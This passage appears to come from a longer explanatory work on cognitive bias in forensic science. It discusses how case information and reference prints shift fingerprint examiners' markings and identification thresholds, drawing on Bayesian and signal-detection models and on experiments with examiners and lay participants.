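One case can't show how common this is. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (2014), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 320. Each examiner got 17 pairs from the same finger and 5 from different fingers, but did not know these proportions. The examiner first saw only the latent print, marked its minutiae and painted each area to show how clear it was. Then the reference print appeared, and the examiner could revise the markings.

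Every examiner added or deleted minutiae after seeing a reference print. They did so in 90.3 per cent of their identifications and in 69.3 per cent of all 2,957 comparisons.

| Examiner's conclusion | Comparisons with added or deleted minutiae, same finger | Comparisons with added or deleted minutiae, different fingers | Minutiae added, same finger | Minutiae added, different fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
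| Identification | 90.3% | (one case) | 21.1% | (one case) |
| Inconclusive | 55.8% | 23.3% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Exclusion | 40.8% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 4.6% |

The last two columns give the added minutiae as a percentage of those first marked. The middle row is the most informative because these examiners had all reached the same conclusion. They added nearly three times as many minutiae when the reference print came from the finger that left the mark, and a wish to justify an identification cannot explain that difference. The reference print was guiding their search. As expected from the imputation model, they added far more in areas they had painted as unclear (30 per cent) than in clear ones (13 per cent).

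Many of the changes examiners make to their markings after seeing the reference print are harmless. When the two prints come from the same finger, a minutia that the reference print suggests is often really there. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the changes and thought most were reasonable, such as marking a detail that the examiner had noticed at first but considered too unclear to mark. Occasionally, though, the panel found marked features that nobody could have detected in the latent without the reference print.

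Even a correctly added minutia can inflate the likelihood ratio if the examiner searches the blurred areas only where the suspect's print has one, because agreements are then easier to find than disagreements. This matters most when there are few other corresponding minutiae. Ulery and colleagues counted 140 identifications based on eight or fewer corresponding minutiae. In 93 of these, the examiner had added at least one of the corresponding minutiae after seeing the reference print, and in 85, the examiner had marked fewer than six of them beforehand.

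In the study's one false identification, the examiner first marked 17 minutiae in the latent and finished with 14, of which 13 were new and one had moved. None of the ten other examiners who compared the same pair made an identification. This examiner had also discarded every original minutia in 16 of 22 comparisons, so carelessness explains the error at least as well as the influence of the reference print. One false identification in 578 comparisons of different fingers is too few to estimate how often changed markings lead to a wrong answer. The study also did not test whether knowing about a criminal record or a supervisor's opinion would increase the changes.

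### Why altered features are hard to correct

Suppose an examiner reports posterior odds of 20 to 1 and states that they start from prior odds of 1 to 50, conditioned on the criminal record. A court that objects to the use of the record can divide 20 by 1/50, recover the likelihood ratio of 1,000, and apply its own prior odds. This works even if the examiner's prior was absurd, as long as the examiner stated it.

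Now suppose the prior odds are the neutral 1 to 200, but the ratio of 1,000 is in doubt. The examiner noticed three of the minutiae behind it, each contributing a factor of 5, only after looking at the suspect's print. If they are real and the examiner would have found them anyway, the ratio is 1,000 and the posterior odds are 5 to 1. If the examiner copied them from the suspect's print, they add no evidence, so the ratio falls to 1,000 divided by 125, or 8, and the posterior odds are 1 to 25. The court cannot choose between these figures because the report gives only the total. The examiner may not be able to choose either, since after an hour of looking back and forth it is hard to remember which print a feature came from first.

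Another examiner can analyze the latent print afresh, because background information affects only the first examiner's markings. But the second examiner must not have seen the suspect's print or heard the first result, or their markings may be influenced too. The court's expert in the Mayfield case knew the FBI's conclusion when he examined the print, and he reached the same one.

The other remedy is to record the examiner's first reading. To get that record, the FBI now reportedly hides reference prints until examiners have written down what they see in the trace, according to the National Commission on Forensic Science. No rule required such a record in 2004, but the examiner had to mark seven minutiae for the computer search. Without those marks, the investigators could not have shown that he changed five of them.

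## How background information lowers the threshold for a match

Two examiners can mark the same features, agree on a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and still report different conclusions because one of them knows that the suspect has a criminal record. Most American examiners report a category instead of the ratio, so they have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they call a comparison an identification, and an examiner who knows about the record accepts weaker evidence.

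### How strong the features have to be

Suppose an examiner reports an identification whenever the posterior odds exceed some number $t$. With LR standing for the likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the features:

$$\text{LR}\times\text{prior odds}>t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\text{LR}>\frac{t}{\text{prior odds}}$$

If $t=10$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91, an identification under the neutral prior odds of 1 to 200 requires a likelihood ratio above 2,000. The print in the running example has a ratio of 1,000, so the examiner reports an inconclusive result. Once the examiner knows about the record, the conditioned prior odds are 1 to 50 and the required ratio falls to 500, so the examiner reports an identification for the same print.

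The record cuts the required ratio to a quarter whatever the value of $t$. An examiner who insisted on posterior odds of 1,000 to 1 would need a ratio of 200,000 without the record and 50,000 with it. A clean record raises the requirement, from 2,000 to 3,000 when $t$ is 10. An examiner with a false belief about how common records are will apply the wrong requirement. If $t$ is 10 and the examiner thinks records are eight times as common among true sources as among other candidates, when they are four times as common, the examiner will accept a ratio of 250 instead of 500.

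Examiners don't do this arithmetic, and nobody tells them what $t$ should be. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2018), in *A formal approach to qualifying and quantifying the ‘goodness’ of forensic identification*, derive it from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the suspect is the source. Identifying the suspect risks a false identification, with an expected loss of $(1-p)$ times the loss from that mistake. Declining to identify the suspect risks a missed identification, with an expected loss of $p$ times the loss from that one. Identifying has the smaller expected loss when

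$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{\text{loss from a false identification}}{\text{loss from a missed identification}}$$

So $t=10$ means that a false identification is ten times as bad as a missed one. The theory doesn't specify whose losses these are. When the examiner can choose between "inconclusive" and "exclusion", one ratio of losses is no longer enough to determine the decision. A consistent examiner will then have a second, lower limit on the posterior odds and will report an exclusion below it. Raising the prior odds makes it harder for a comparison to fall below that limit, so the record makes exclusions rarer as well as identifications more common.

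Background information would not affect a decision rule that ignored probabilities. Biedermann and colleagues consider one such rule, minimax, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Since a false identification is the worst outcome, an examiner who followed this rule would never identify anyone.

Reading the file improves the examiner's results by the examiner's own standard. Of the 201,000 imaginary investigations, 1,200 produce matching features with a ratio of 1,000. An examiner who has not read the file calls all 1,200 inconclusive. One who has read it makes 420 identifications, of which 400 are right and 20 wrong. Even if each wrong identification counts ten times as much as a right one, the right ones outweigh the wrong ones by 400 to 200. But all 20 innocent people identified have records, and another 180 innocent suspects whose prints agree just as well get an inconclusive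 result because they have none.

### Two cut-offs on a scale of similarity

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *The application of signal detection theory to decision making* (2001) aimed to make the theory accessible to forensic scientists. In a fingerprint comparison, the examiner forms an impression of how similar the two prints are, which the theory treats as a point on a line. Prints from the same finger usually look more alike than prints from different fingers, but a smeared print can look unlike another print from the same finger, and prints from different people can look very similar. The impressions therefore form two overlapping bell curves, one for same-finger pairs and one for different-finger pairs.

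The examiner places two cut-offs on the line. A pair above the upper one is an identification, a pair below the lower one is an exclusion, and anything in between is inconclusive. Lowering the upper cut-off, the identification threshold, reduces missed identifications but increases false ones, and raising it does the opposite. Only greater skill, which separates the curves, can reduce both. *How to make better forensic decisions* argues on this basis that examiners could also answer the inconclusive cases, with a measurable chance of being right, but choose not to. It proposes making them choose between identification and exclusion every time.

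Thompson's 2023 article on decision thresholds fits such a model to the best-known test of fingerprint examiners, reported in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). In that test, 169 examiners each received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The different-finger pairs were difficult results from searches of an FBI database covering more than 58 million people. When the latent print was good enough for an identification, examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, or 0.15 per cent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 per cent of the same-finger pairs.

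Thompson set the scale by giving the different-finger curve a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best fit to the data had a same-finger curve with a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54, an exclusion cut-off of 1.21 and an identification threshold of 2.97. These values imply the following answers.

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 64% | 29% | 7% |
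| Different fingers | 0.15% | 11% | 89% |

The examiners in the study were therefore cautious about identifying and much less cautious about excluding.

### What an identification is worth as evidence

The features of the print in the running example have a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A court that hears only the word "identification" needs the likelihood ratio of the report instead. This is the rate at which the examiner reports an identification for pairs of prints from the same finger, divided by the rate for pairs from different fingers. It is an average over every print that the examiner would call an identification, strong or weak.

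Busey and Coon (2023), in *Not all identification conclusions are equal*, estimated likelihood ratios for 60 pairs of prints from the spread of examiners' answers. For one pair, 28 of 46 examiners using the usual three-answer scale reported an identification, and the estimated ratio was about 8. For another, all 37 did, and the ratio was about 118,000. A juror could therefore hear "identification" for two pairs with very different estimated ratios. The estimates measure agreement among examiners rather than the rarity of the ridges, so the exact values depend on the model.

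The report's likelihood ratio also depends on where the examiner sets the threshold. The table gives Thompson's figures beside slightly lower ones recalculated from the published parameters.

| Identification threshold | Same-finger pairs identified | Different-finger pairs identified | Ratio of the report (Thompson) | Ratio of the report (recalculated) | Ratio of the features right at the threshold |
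|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 64% | 0.15% | about 500 | 430 | 50 |
| 2.75 | 69% | 0.30% | about 250 | 230 | 25 |
| 2.00 | 84% | 2.3% | 38.7 | 37 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from 2.97 to 2.75 adds about 5 percentage points to the true identifications and 0.15 to the false ones. The extra identifications therefore have a ratio of only about 35, which lowers the average. At a threshold of 2.00, the weakest prints that the examiner still identifies are only three times as probable if the suspect is the source as they are if someone else is. Thompson points out that, whatever the parameters, any reduction in the threshold makes an identification weaker evidence when the curves are normal and the threshold lies where they overlap.

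The overall level is less certain than the pattern. The study's raw rates give a ratio of about 420, but the denominator is based on six errors, so sampling error alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 190 to 1,100.

In the same model, an examiner at the study's threshold identifies prints whose features have a ratio of 50 or more. If the record multiplies the prior odds by 4 and the examiner keeps $t$ the same, a ratio of 12.5 is enough. The identification threshold then falls from 2.97 to about 2.52, and the exclusion cut-off falls from 1.21 to about 0.51 by the same reasoning. False identifications rise from 0.15 to 0.59 per cent of different-finger pairs, and the ratio of the report drops from 430 to about 126. The word in the report stays the same, so a court that knows the 2011 study would still give it a ratio of 400 or 500.

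A court would have trouble finding out what threshold an examiner used in a particular case. In *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) uncovered a latent print in 13 steps for 56 American examiners, asking for a conclusion at each step. One examiner identified the print at every step, and six never did, even with the whole latent in view. Examiners with more stress or a stronger need for closure (a dislike of leaving questions open) tended to identify more, but both correlations were modest and the study did not correct for testing several correlations at once. Both prints in each pair came from the same finger, so an examiner who identified early may have been skilled rather than lax. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* recommends equal numbers of same-source and different-source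 pairs.

An examiner does not always reach the same decision about the same prints. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months, and the examiners repeated 89 per cent of their identifications. Most of the decisions that changed became inconclusive, as one would expect of prints near a threshold. Experiments can test whether case information moves examiners' thresholds in practice.

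### A model legal system

Thompson modelled a simple legal system with two kinds of evidence to see how a shift in the threshold would affect verdicts. An eyewitness identifies 80 per cent of guilty suspects and 30 per cent of innocent ones. A fingerprint examiner compares the prints, with error rates taken from the fitted model. The court convicts if both identify the suspect. It acquits if the eyewitness does not identify the suspect or the examiner excludes them. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect and the prints are inconclusive, the court convicts half the time.

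Thompson then lowered both cut-offs together, in steps. The last three columns of the table give the total score per 100 suspects for different proportions of guilty suspects. Each correct verdict scores 1, each false acquittal −1 and each false conviction −10.

| Identification / exclusion cut-off | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Ratio | Utility, 10% guilty | Utility, 50% guilty | Utility, 90% guilty |
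|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 / 1.75 | 53.2% | 0.61% | 87 | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.00 / 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.61% | 39 | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 2.75 / 1.00 | 66.0% | 2.43% | 27 | 69 | 53 | 36 |
| 2.50 / 0.75 | 69.6% | 3.48% | 20 | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| 2.00 / 0.25 | 74.4% | 6.30% | 11 | 33 | 40 | 47 |
| 1.75 / 0.00 | 76.4% | 8.10% | 9 | 15 | 32 | 49 |

Between the second row and the fifth, the share of guilty suspects convicted rises by a fifth, and the share of innocent suspects convicted nearly quadruples. These shares are the same whether the examiner lowers the cut-offs for everyone or only after hearing that an eyewitness has picked out the suspect, because this court convicts only suspects whom an eyewitness has picked out.

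Thompson presents the result mainly as a warning about the identification threshold, but most of the extra false convictions come from the exclusion cut-off. With the identification threshold at 2.00 and the exclusion cut-off at 0.25, the examiner identifies about 2 per cent of innocent suspects and reports an inconclusive result for 38 per cent. The court convicts half of the suspects with inconclusive results whom the eyewitness has also identified. The effect of moving only the identification threshold depends considerably on how the court treats an inconclusive report.

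| Identification threshold falls from 3.00 to 2.00 | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion cut-off falls too, from 1.25 to 0.25 (Thompson) | 62% to 74% | 1.6% to 6.3% |
| Exclusion cut-off stays at 1.25 | 62% to 71% | 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Exclusion cut-off stays, and an inconclusive report always leads to acquittal | 51% to 67% | 0.04% to 0.7% |

The lower threshold looks almost harmless in the second row, but in the third it multiplies false convictions by 17. The derivation from the prior odds shows that incriminating information ought to lower both cut-offs, so Thompson's choice to move them together is reasonable. The criminal record would shift the cut-offs to 2.52 and 0.51, and the court would then convict 4.7 per cent of innocent suspects instead of 1.7 per cent, and 69 per cent of guilty suspects instead of 63 per cent.

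Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, write that the analysis proves that lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. It does prove this, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how courts treat inconclusive results, about which the model makes an assumption.

### When most suspects are guilty

The utility columns seem to support examiners reading the case file. If 10 per cent of suspects are guilty, the strictest cut-offs are best. If half are guilty, the best cut-offs are 3.00 and 1.25, very close to the ones examiners used in the 2011 study. If 90 per cent are guilty, the loosest cut-offs are best, even though a conviction is then much weaker evidence that the defendant did it.

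Whether lower cut-offs improve the total score depends on how many suspects are guilty. If 900 of 1,000 suspects are guilty, lowering the cut-offs from 3.00 / 1.25 to 2.00 / 0.25 convicts 108 more guilty people, each of whom moves the score from −1 to 1, a gain of 216. It also convicts about 5 more innocent people, each of whom moves the score from 1 to −10, a loss of about 52. If only 100 are guilty, the same change convicts 12 more guilty people and 42 more innocent people, a gain of 24 and a loss of 464. The gain and loss are equal when about 68 per cent of suspects are guilty.

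Correct verdicts also score points in this scheme, so a false conviction scores 11 points less than a correct acquittal, and a false acquittal scores 2 points less than a correct conviction. A false conviction is therefore only 5.5 times as bad as a false acquittal. If correct verdicts scored 0, the ratio would be the intended 10 and the balance would move to about 80 per cent. A low threshold would still be better when 90 per cent of suspects are guilty.

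Curley and colleagues have a point when they suggest that task-irrelevant information may sometimes make examiners' decisions more accurate. Thompson accepts that examiners might improve the overall utility of the system if they reliably set high thresholds for suspects who were probably innocent and low thresholds for those who were probably guilty, but gives three reasons why they should not try.

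First, examiners cannot judge how strong the rest of the case is, because they hear about it from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. In the model, the person who sets the cut-offs knows that 90 per cent of suspects are guilty. A real examiner who assumed 90 per cent when the true figure was 50 per cent would choose the last row of the table and score 32 instead of 54.

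Judging the whole case is also not the examiner's job, as the National Commission on Forensic Science had said. Examiners who do it anyway may mislead a court that takes their report as independent evidence into counting the same facts twice. In what Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox, judging the whole case can make an examiner more accurate while making the court less accurate.

The last reason is moral. A court that adds up utilities can convict a few more innocent people as long as it also convicts enough guilty ones. The legal scholar Edward Cheng, whom Thompson cites, argues that Western legal systems have instead accepted some loss of utility to keep the risk to each innocent defendant acceptably low. On that view, the proportion of guilty suspects should matter little, if at all. The public may be less protective of innocent defendants, since some surveys find that people consider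 false acquittals almost as bad as false convictions, although it is unclear how much thought goes into the answers.

Thompson concludes that no threshold is neutral, since every choice shifts risk between the guilty and the innocent. He therefore thinks lawyers should help to set it. An examiner who varies the threshold from case to case should at least disclose this. Disclosure seems right, but it would be hard while the threshold exists only in the examiner's head.

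### How far the model can be trusted

Thompson offers the model as an illustration and does not claim that its conviction rates resemble real ones. In the model, whoever left the print is guilty, so it does not cover cases like that of Alan Beaman, who had good reason to have touched the clock radio. It also has no second examiner. In the 2011 study, no two examiners made the same false identification, and Ulery and colleagues concluded that routine checks by a second examiner who did not know the first answer would have caught all six errors.

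The examiners in that study also knew they were being tested. Thompson uses this to challenge commentators who treat the error rates from such studies as the error rates of a whole forensic discipline. If examiners use a threshold of 2.50 in casework instead of 2.97, the model's false identification rate is about 0.6 per cent, four times the rate at 2.97. Albright and colleagues draw the same conclusion about tests that examiners can recognise as tests. Examiners might instead be more careful in casework, because a real suspect's liberty is at stake.

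An examiner who reports a likelihood ratio doesn't need a threshold for a match. Thompson thinks this format may therefore be less open to bias, but warns that an examiner who has heard about an eyewitness may still give a higher ratio for the same prints.

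## What experiments on forensic examiners have found

If examiners who hear that a suspect has confessed report more matches, the confession may have raised their prior odds, changed which features they mark, or lowered their threshold for an identification. Most experiments record only the examiner's conclusion, so they can show that background information changed an answer but rarely which of these effects was responsible.

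### Examiners who unknowingly repeated their own cases

The best-known experiment used the FBI's error in the Madrid case as a false context. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at an unspecified time in the next 12 months. For each expert, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in 2000. A colleague then asked the expert to examine the pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched. The experts had their usual equipment and unlimited time, and the researchers told them to ignore the context and judge only the prints.

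One expert declared a match again, three now reported a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide. The original answers were almost certainly right, because two other experienced examiners who knew nothing about the study had confirmed all five pairs as matches. The paper's title refers to erroneous identifications, but the errors in this experiment were missed identifications.

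The experiment had no control group of examiners who repeated their old cases without the story. Some examiners would have changed their answers anyway. In the retest by Ulery and colleagues, examiners failed to repeat 11 per cent of their identifications. If each of the five experts had an 11 per cent chance of changing, four or more would change about once in 1,500 such experiments, so chance is a poor explanation. But Dror and colleagues also defend their small sample by arguing that even with ten times as many experts, and no further changes, about 10 per cent would have proved susceptible. That result would not be evidence of an effect of context, because about as many examiners change their answers without any.

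The story was also much stronger than the information in an ordinary case file. Anyone who believed it already knew that the prints did not match, since the FBI had withdrawn its identification. An expert who put the prior odds that the suspect left the print at 1 to 100,000 would need a likelihood ratio of 100,000 to reach even odds. Lower prior odds could therefore explain all four changes even if the experts saw the ridges correctly. The experts may equally have discounted similarities or required more of them, and Dror and colleagues list both as possibilities.

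Cuellar and colleagues use this experiment to illustrate their bias factor. They assign a factor of 2 to each of the three examiners who switched to a non-match, 1.5 to the one who could not decide and 1 to the one who did not change, and they report an average of 1.7. Their printed sum has 3s in place of the 2s, which would give an average of 2.3, but the 2s in the text do give 1.7. These values are assumed, though they call them plausible, and they are in the wrong direction, because a factor above 1 raises the odds that the suspect is the source and the story about the FBI lowered them.

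In Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners, features at the identification threshold have a likelihood ratio of about 50, and those at the exclusion cut-off about 0.44. If examiners see the same features and keep the same standards, their odds have to fall by a factor of more than 100 before an identification becomes an exclusion. Halving the odds would move examiners toward exclusion, but by far too little to cause that change.

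### Confessions and alibis

Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, tested the effect of more ordinary case information. Six fingerprint experts each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, four they had judged to be matches and four they had excluded. Half of the pairs came with case information, such as that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The other half came with none and served as a control, which the Madrid experiment lacked.

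The experts changed six of their 48 decisions, and only two of the six experts were consistent throughout. Later papers often say that context changed 17 per cent of the judgements, which is 4 of the 24 made with context. The experts also changed 2 of the 24 made without it, or 8 per cent. If context had made no difference, four or more of the six changes would still have fallen among the decisions made with context about one time in three. The result points in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence that context had an effect.

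Five of the six changes were on pairs that the experts had originally rated as difficult. This fits an earlier experiment by the same group, in which emotional stories made university students more likely to declare a match only if the prints were unclear. A change in the examiner's prior odds should produce the same pattern. If a criminal record lowers the likelihood ratio needed to declare a match from 2,000 to 500, the answer changes only for prints with a ratio between those two figures, so very clear and very poor prints get the same answer either way.

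### A DNA mixture without the case file

DNA analysis leaves less to judgement than fingerprint comparison, except when a sample contains DNA from several people. *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* (Curley, Munro and colleagues) describes an experiment by Dror and Hampikian (2011) that used such a mixture from a real gang rape case. One of the attackers had testified against another man in exchange for a lower sentence, and the laboratory had concluded that it could not exclude that man as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same material to 17 other analysts without mentioning the testimony. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original laboratory.

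The comparison is between 17 analysts and a single laboratory, which may have differed from them in ways other than knowing about the case. Laboratories also disagree about mixtures when no context is involved. In two exercises, with 69 and 108 laboratories, participants interpreted the same mixtures, and their answers to the harder ones varied considerably. Five of the 17 analysts did not exclude the man even though they knew nothing about the case, so a laboratory that knew nothing about it might not have either. Nobody knows who was right, because the true contributors are uncertain.

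### Experiments that found little or no effect

Hall and Player (2008) tested 70 fingerprint experts from London's Metropolitan Police, with three months to 30 years of experience. They placed a poor-quality print from a known finger on the corner of a £50 note and randomly assigned the experts to two groups, telling one that the crime was forgery and the other that it was murder. Many in the murder group said this information had affected their analysis, but the two groups' conclusions did not differ significantly. Examiners may overestimate or underestimate their own bias. In a survey that Curley and colleagues describe, forensic experts readily recognised bias in other disciplines, less readily in their own, and least of all in themselves.

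Kerstholt and colleagues found no effect of task-irrelevant information on shoe-print examiners in 2007, or on firearms examiners comparing bullets in 2010. In the 2010 paper, they also compared the first and second examiners in real firearms cases. The second examiner was more likely to conclude that the gun had fired the bullets, although the researchers had expected the first examiner, who knew more about the case, to be more biased. Curley and colleagues call the second examiner's answers more biased. That goes beyond the evidence, because nobody knew which guns had fired which bullets.

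Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage*, found that context affected experts but made them more cautious. They asked fingerprint specialists to check someone else's comparisons. One group had no information about earlier conclusions, another read a report that suggested the answers, and a third heard the answers from an internationally known expert who pretended the case was his own. Both groups given suggested answers reached significantly fewer definite conclusions than the control group, and fewer wrong ones. When Langenburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with laypeople, the suggestions caused many of them to make errors. Curley and colleagues count 46 errors by the laypeople and 4 by the experts.

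A change in the prior odds does not easily explain the experts' caution. Trusting a colleague's identification would raise the prior odds, which cannot make both identifications and exclusions rarer. The general shift to "inconclusive" suggests that the experts required stronger evidence for either answer, perhaps because they suspected a trap or did not want to contradict a famous colleague. The FBI's examiners did not react this way to a respected colleague's identification in the Madrid case, but they were not taking part in an experiment.

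Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, gave fingerprint examiners and students different amounts of information about a case before they compared fingerprints and shoe prints. Withholding the information, or removing only the irrelevant parts, had no effect. The examiners were better than the students at comparing fingerprints but not shoe prints, so their skill seems specific to fingerprints.

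### How much the experiments can detect

Cooper and Meterko's 2019 systematic review reported that 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines demonstrate the influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The count shows that the effect is widespread, but not how large it is.

According to Curley and colleagues, Cooper and Meterko also found many flaws in the research. Samples were often too small, some researchers used statistical tests whose assumptions their data did not meet, and none explained how they had randomised participants. Curley and colleagues conclude that the studies are "not proper experiments", which is too harsh, because a researcher can randomise correctly without describing how. Participants also differed in how much they knew about the purpose of the research, and those who guess it may give the answer they think the researcher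 wants. In the Open University's *CSI*, Curley and Munro add that some studies did not measure accuracy, which matters because a changed answer may still be correct.

The Madrid experiment was one of the most realistic because it tested examiners in their own workplaces without their knowledge, but it had only five participants. Larger experiments are usually less realistic because they need volunteers who know they are being observed, and many use students.

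Small samples also weaken the evidence from studies that found no effect. In Thompson's model, a criminal record that multiplies the prior odds by 4 raises the share of same-finger pairs that an examiner identifies from 64 to about 74 per cent. If each examiner judged one pair, an experiment would need about 320 examiners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. With 35 in each group, about the size of Hall and Player's, the chance would be roughly 15 per cent. Examiners who judge many pairs each would provide more information. An effect on false identifications is even harder to detect. The same record raises their rate from 0.15 to 0.59 per cent of different-finger pairs, and detecting that increase would take about 2,700 such comparisons in each group.

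A null result from 70 experts is good evidence against an effect as large as the one in the Madrid experiment, but very weak evidence against an effect that would quadruple false identifications.

### Separating features from thresholds

Searston, Tangen and Eva, in *Putting bias into context*, used signal detection theory to test whether case information affects people's skill at comparing prints or only their threshold for saying "match". In their first experiment, participants said "match" more often when the crime was severe, but were about as good at telling matching prints from non-matching ones, which suggests a lower threshold. The severity of a crime gives no reason to think that the suspect left the print, so it should not change the prior odds. But it may make letting the culprit go seem worse, which would lower the odds an examiner requires to declare a match.

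Curley and colleagues take this result as evidence that context does not always lead to errors. But a lower threshold shifts errors towards false identifications, even if total accuracy hardly changes.

Signal detection theory cannot fully distinguish a lower threshold from a change in how examiners perceive the features. If knowing about a criminal record made every pair of prints look 0.45 units more similar on Thompson's scale, the examiner would give the same answers as one who saw the prints accurately but lowered the identification threshold from 2.97 to 2.52. Researchers would need a record of the features each examiner marked to tell the two apart.

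*The potential (negative) influence of observational biases at the analysis stage* tested whether case information or a visible reference print changed how forensic science students at Lausanne analysed a trace before comparing it. Neither had an effect. In a 2014 study by Ulery and colleagues, by contrast, every examiner revised their markings after seeing a reference print. Those examiners were already comparing the trace with a second print and had a reason to look at it again, whereas the students were still analysing it.

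Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, asked practising examiners whether latent prints were good enough to compare. The examiners were more inclined to accept a latent, even a very poor one, when it came with a reference print from another finger than when they saw it alone. Being told that a colleague had already made an identification from the latent in a major case had less influence, and they still tended to reject latents that examiners had previously found unsuitable.

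The evidence that seeing a reference print changes how examiners read a trace is better than the evidence that knowing about a confession or criminal record does. Knowing about them could still affect the reading indirectly, by giving an examiner a reason to keep searching a blurred area for a feature that the suspect's print has.

### Other people's answers

In some experiments, the background information is another examiner's conclusion. Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) studied the peer review of real firearms cases, in which a second examiner assesses how strongly the marks on bullets or cartridge cases support a conclusion. According to Forensic Resource Counsel's *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* (2021), the two examiners disagreed on about 42.3 per cent of conclusions when the second did not know the first's conclusion, and on about 12.5 per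 cent when the second did. The final report was also more likely to adopt the higher-status examiner's conclusion, with odds about 2.5 times as high.

A review is meant to catch the first examiner's mistakes. If reviewers who don't know the first examiner's conclusions would disagree with about 42 in 100, and those who do know them disagree with only 12 or 13, then knowing them suppresses about 70 per cent of the disagreements. Some of those disagreements would have concerned small differences in strength rather than opposite conclusions. Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy, and a reviewer who moves towards a competent colleague's opinion may often end up closer to the truth.

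Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, ran a larger and better-controlled experiment with members of the public instead of examiners. Each of the 195 participants watched 36 short videos, in the style of security footage, of a man walking down a corridor. After each video, they decided whether a photograph showed the same man. Before some of the photographs, a message said that a super-recogniser (someone with exceptional ability to recognise faces) had said that the photograph did or did not match the video. Before the others, the message said that no super-recogniser had seen the photograph. The super-recogniser's answers were invented and were right half the time.

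The next table converts the average scores into the percentage of photographs that participants called a match.

| Message about the super-recogniser | Called a match, same man | Called a match, different man | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it was a match | 84% | 25% | 3.4 |
| Had not seen it | 82% | 21% | 3.9 |
| Said it was not a match | 76% | 17% | 4.5 |

Participants who were told that a pair matched said "match" more often, whether or not it did. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of the participant's answer, which falls as the message becomes more favourable to a match. The distance between the two bell curves is the standard measure of how well people tell matching from non-matching pairs. It was 1.66 after either kind of message and 1.72 when participants were given no opinion from a super-recogniser. The messages seem to have changed how willing people were to say "match"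 but had little effect on their ability to tell the pairs apart. Either higher prior odds or a lower threshold for saying "match" would produce this pattern.

Blurry video reduced accuracy but did not make the effect stronger, which is surprising if ambiguity makes people more open to bias. Participants who did well on a separate face recognition test were not protected from the messages, but only one of the 195 scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser.

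### Confidence scores and criminal records

Computer systems that search for fingerprints or faces also suggest answers by ranking the candidates they find. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a 2012 experiment in which Dror, Wertheim and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on the print at the top and were more likely to judge it a match, whether or not it was correct.

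In an ordinary search, the top candidate is more likely to be the source than lower-ranked ones, but the computer ranks the candidates by comparing the same ridges that the examiner is about to compare. An examiner who raises the prior odds because of the rank and then multiplies by the full likelihood ratio for the ridges counts much of the evidence twice.

Stewart and Kukucka had 149 American adults with no particular training compare a real security-camera image of a criminal suspect with three similar-looking faces from the internet, which a facial recognition program had supposedly found. Each face came with a made-up confidence score in one task and a made-up biography in the other, both assigned at random. Participants rated each face's similarity to the image from 1 to 7, then chose one of the three as the criminal, or none.

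| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of choices among those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Confidence score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Confidence score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime took place | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

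The confidence scores changed how similar the faces looked but had no effect on whom people chose. The criminal record had only a small effect on the ratings but roughly doubled a candidate's share of the choices. The scores may have altered the features people saw, while the record moved their prior odds or lowered their threshold. However, Stewart and Kukucka could not tell whether the results differed because of the kind of information or the race of the faces, which were all white in the first task and all Black in the second. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare.

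Participants had some reason to choose the man with convictions, since they had to say who had committed the crime and a record is evidence about that. It was unreasonable to choose the man who was in prison at the time, but about 22 people did, slightly more than chose the Coast Guard veteran. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" but missed the dates. Only 21 of the 149 passed the attention check, and the researchers dropped their plan to exclude those who failed it.

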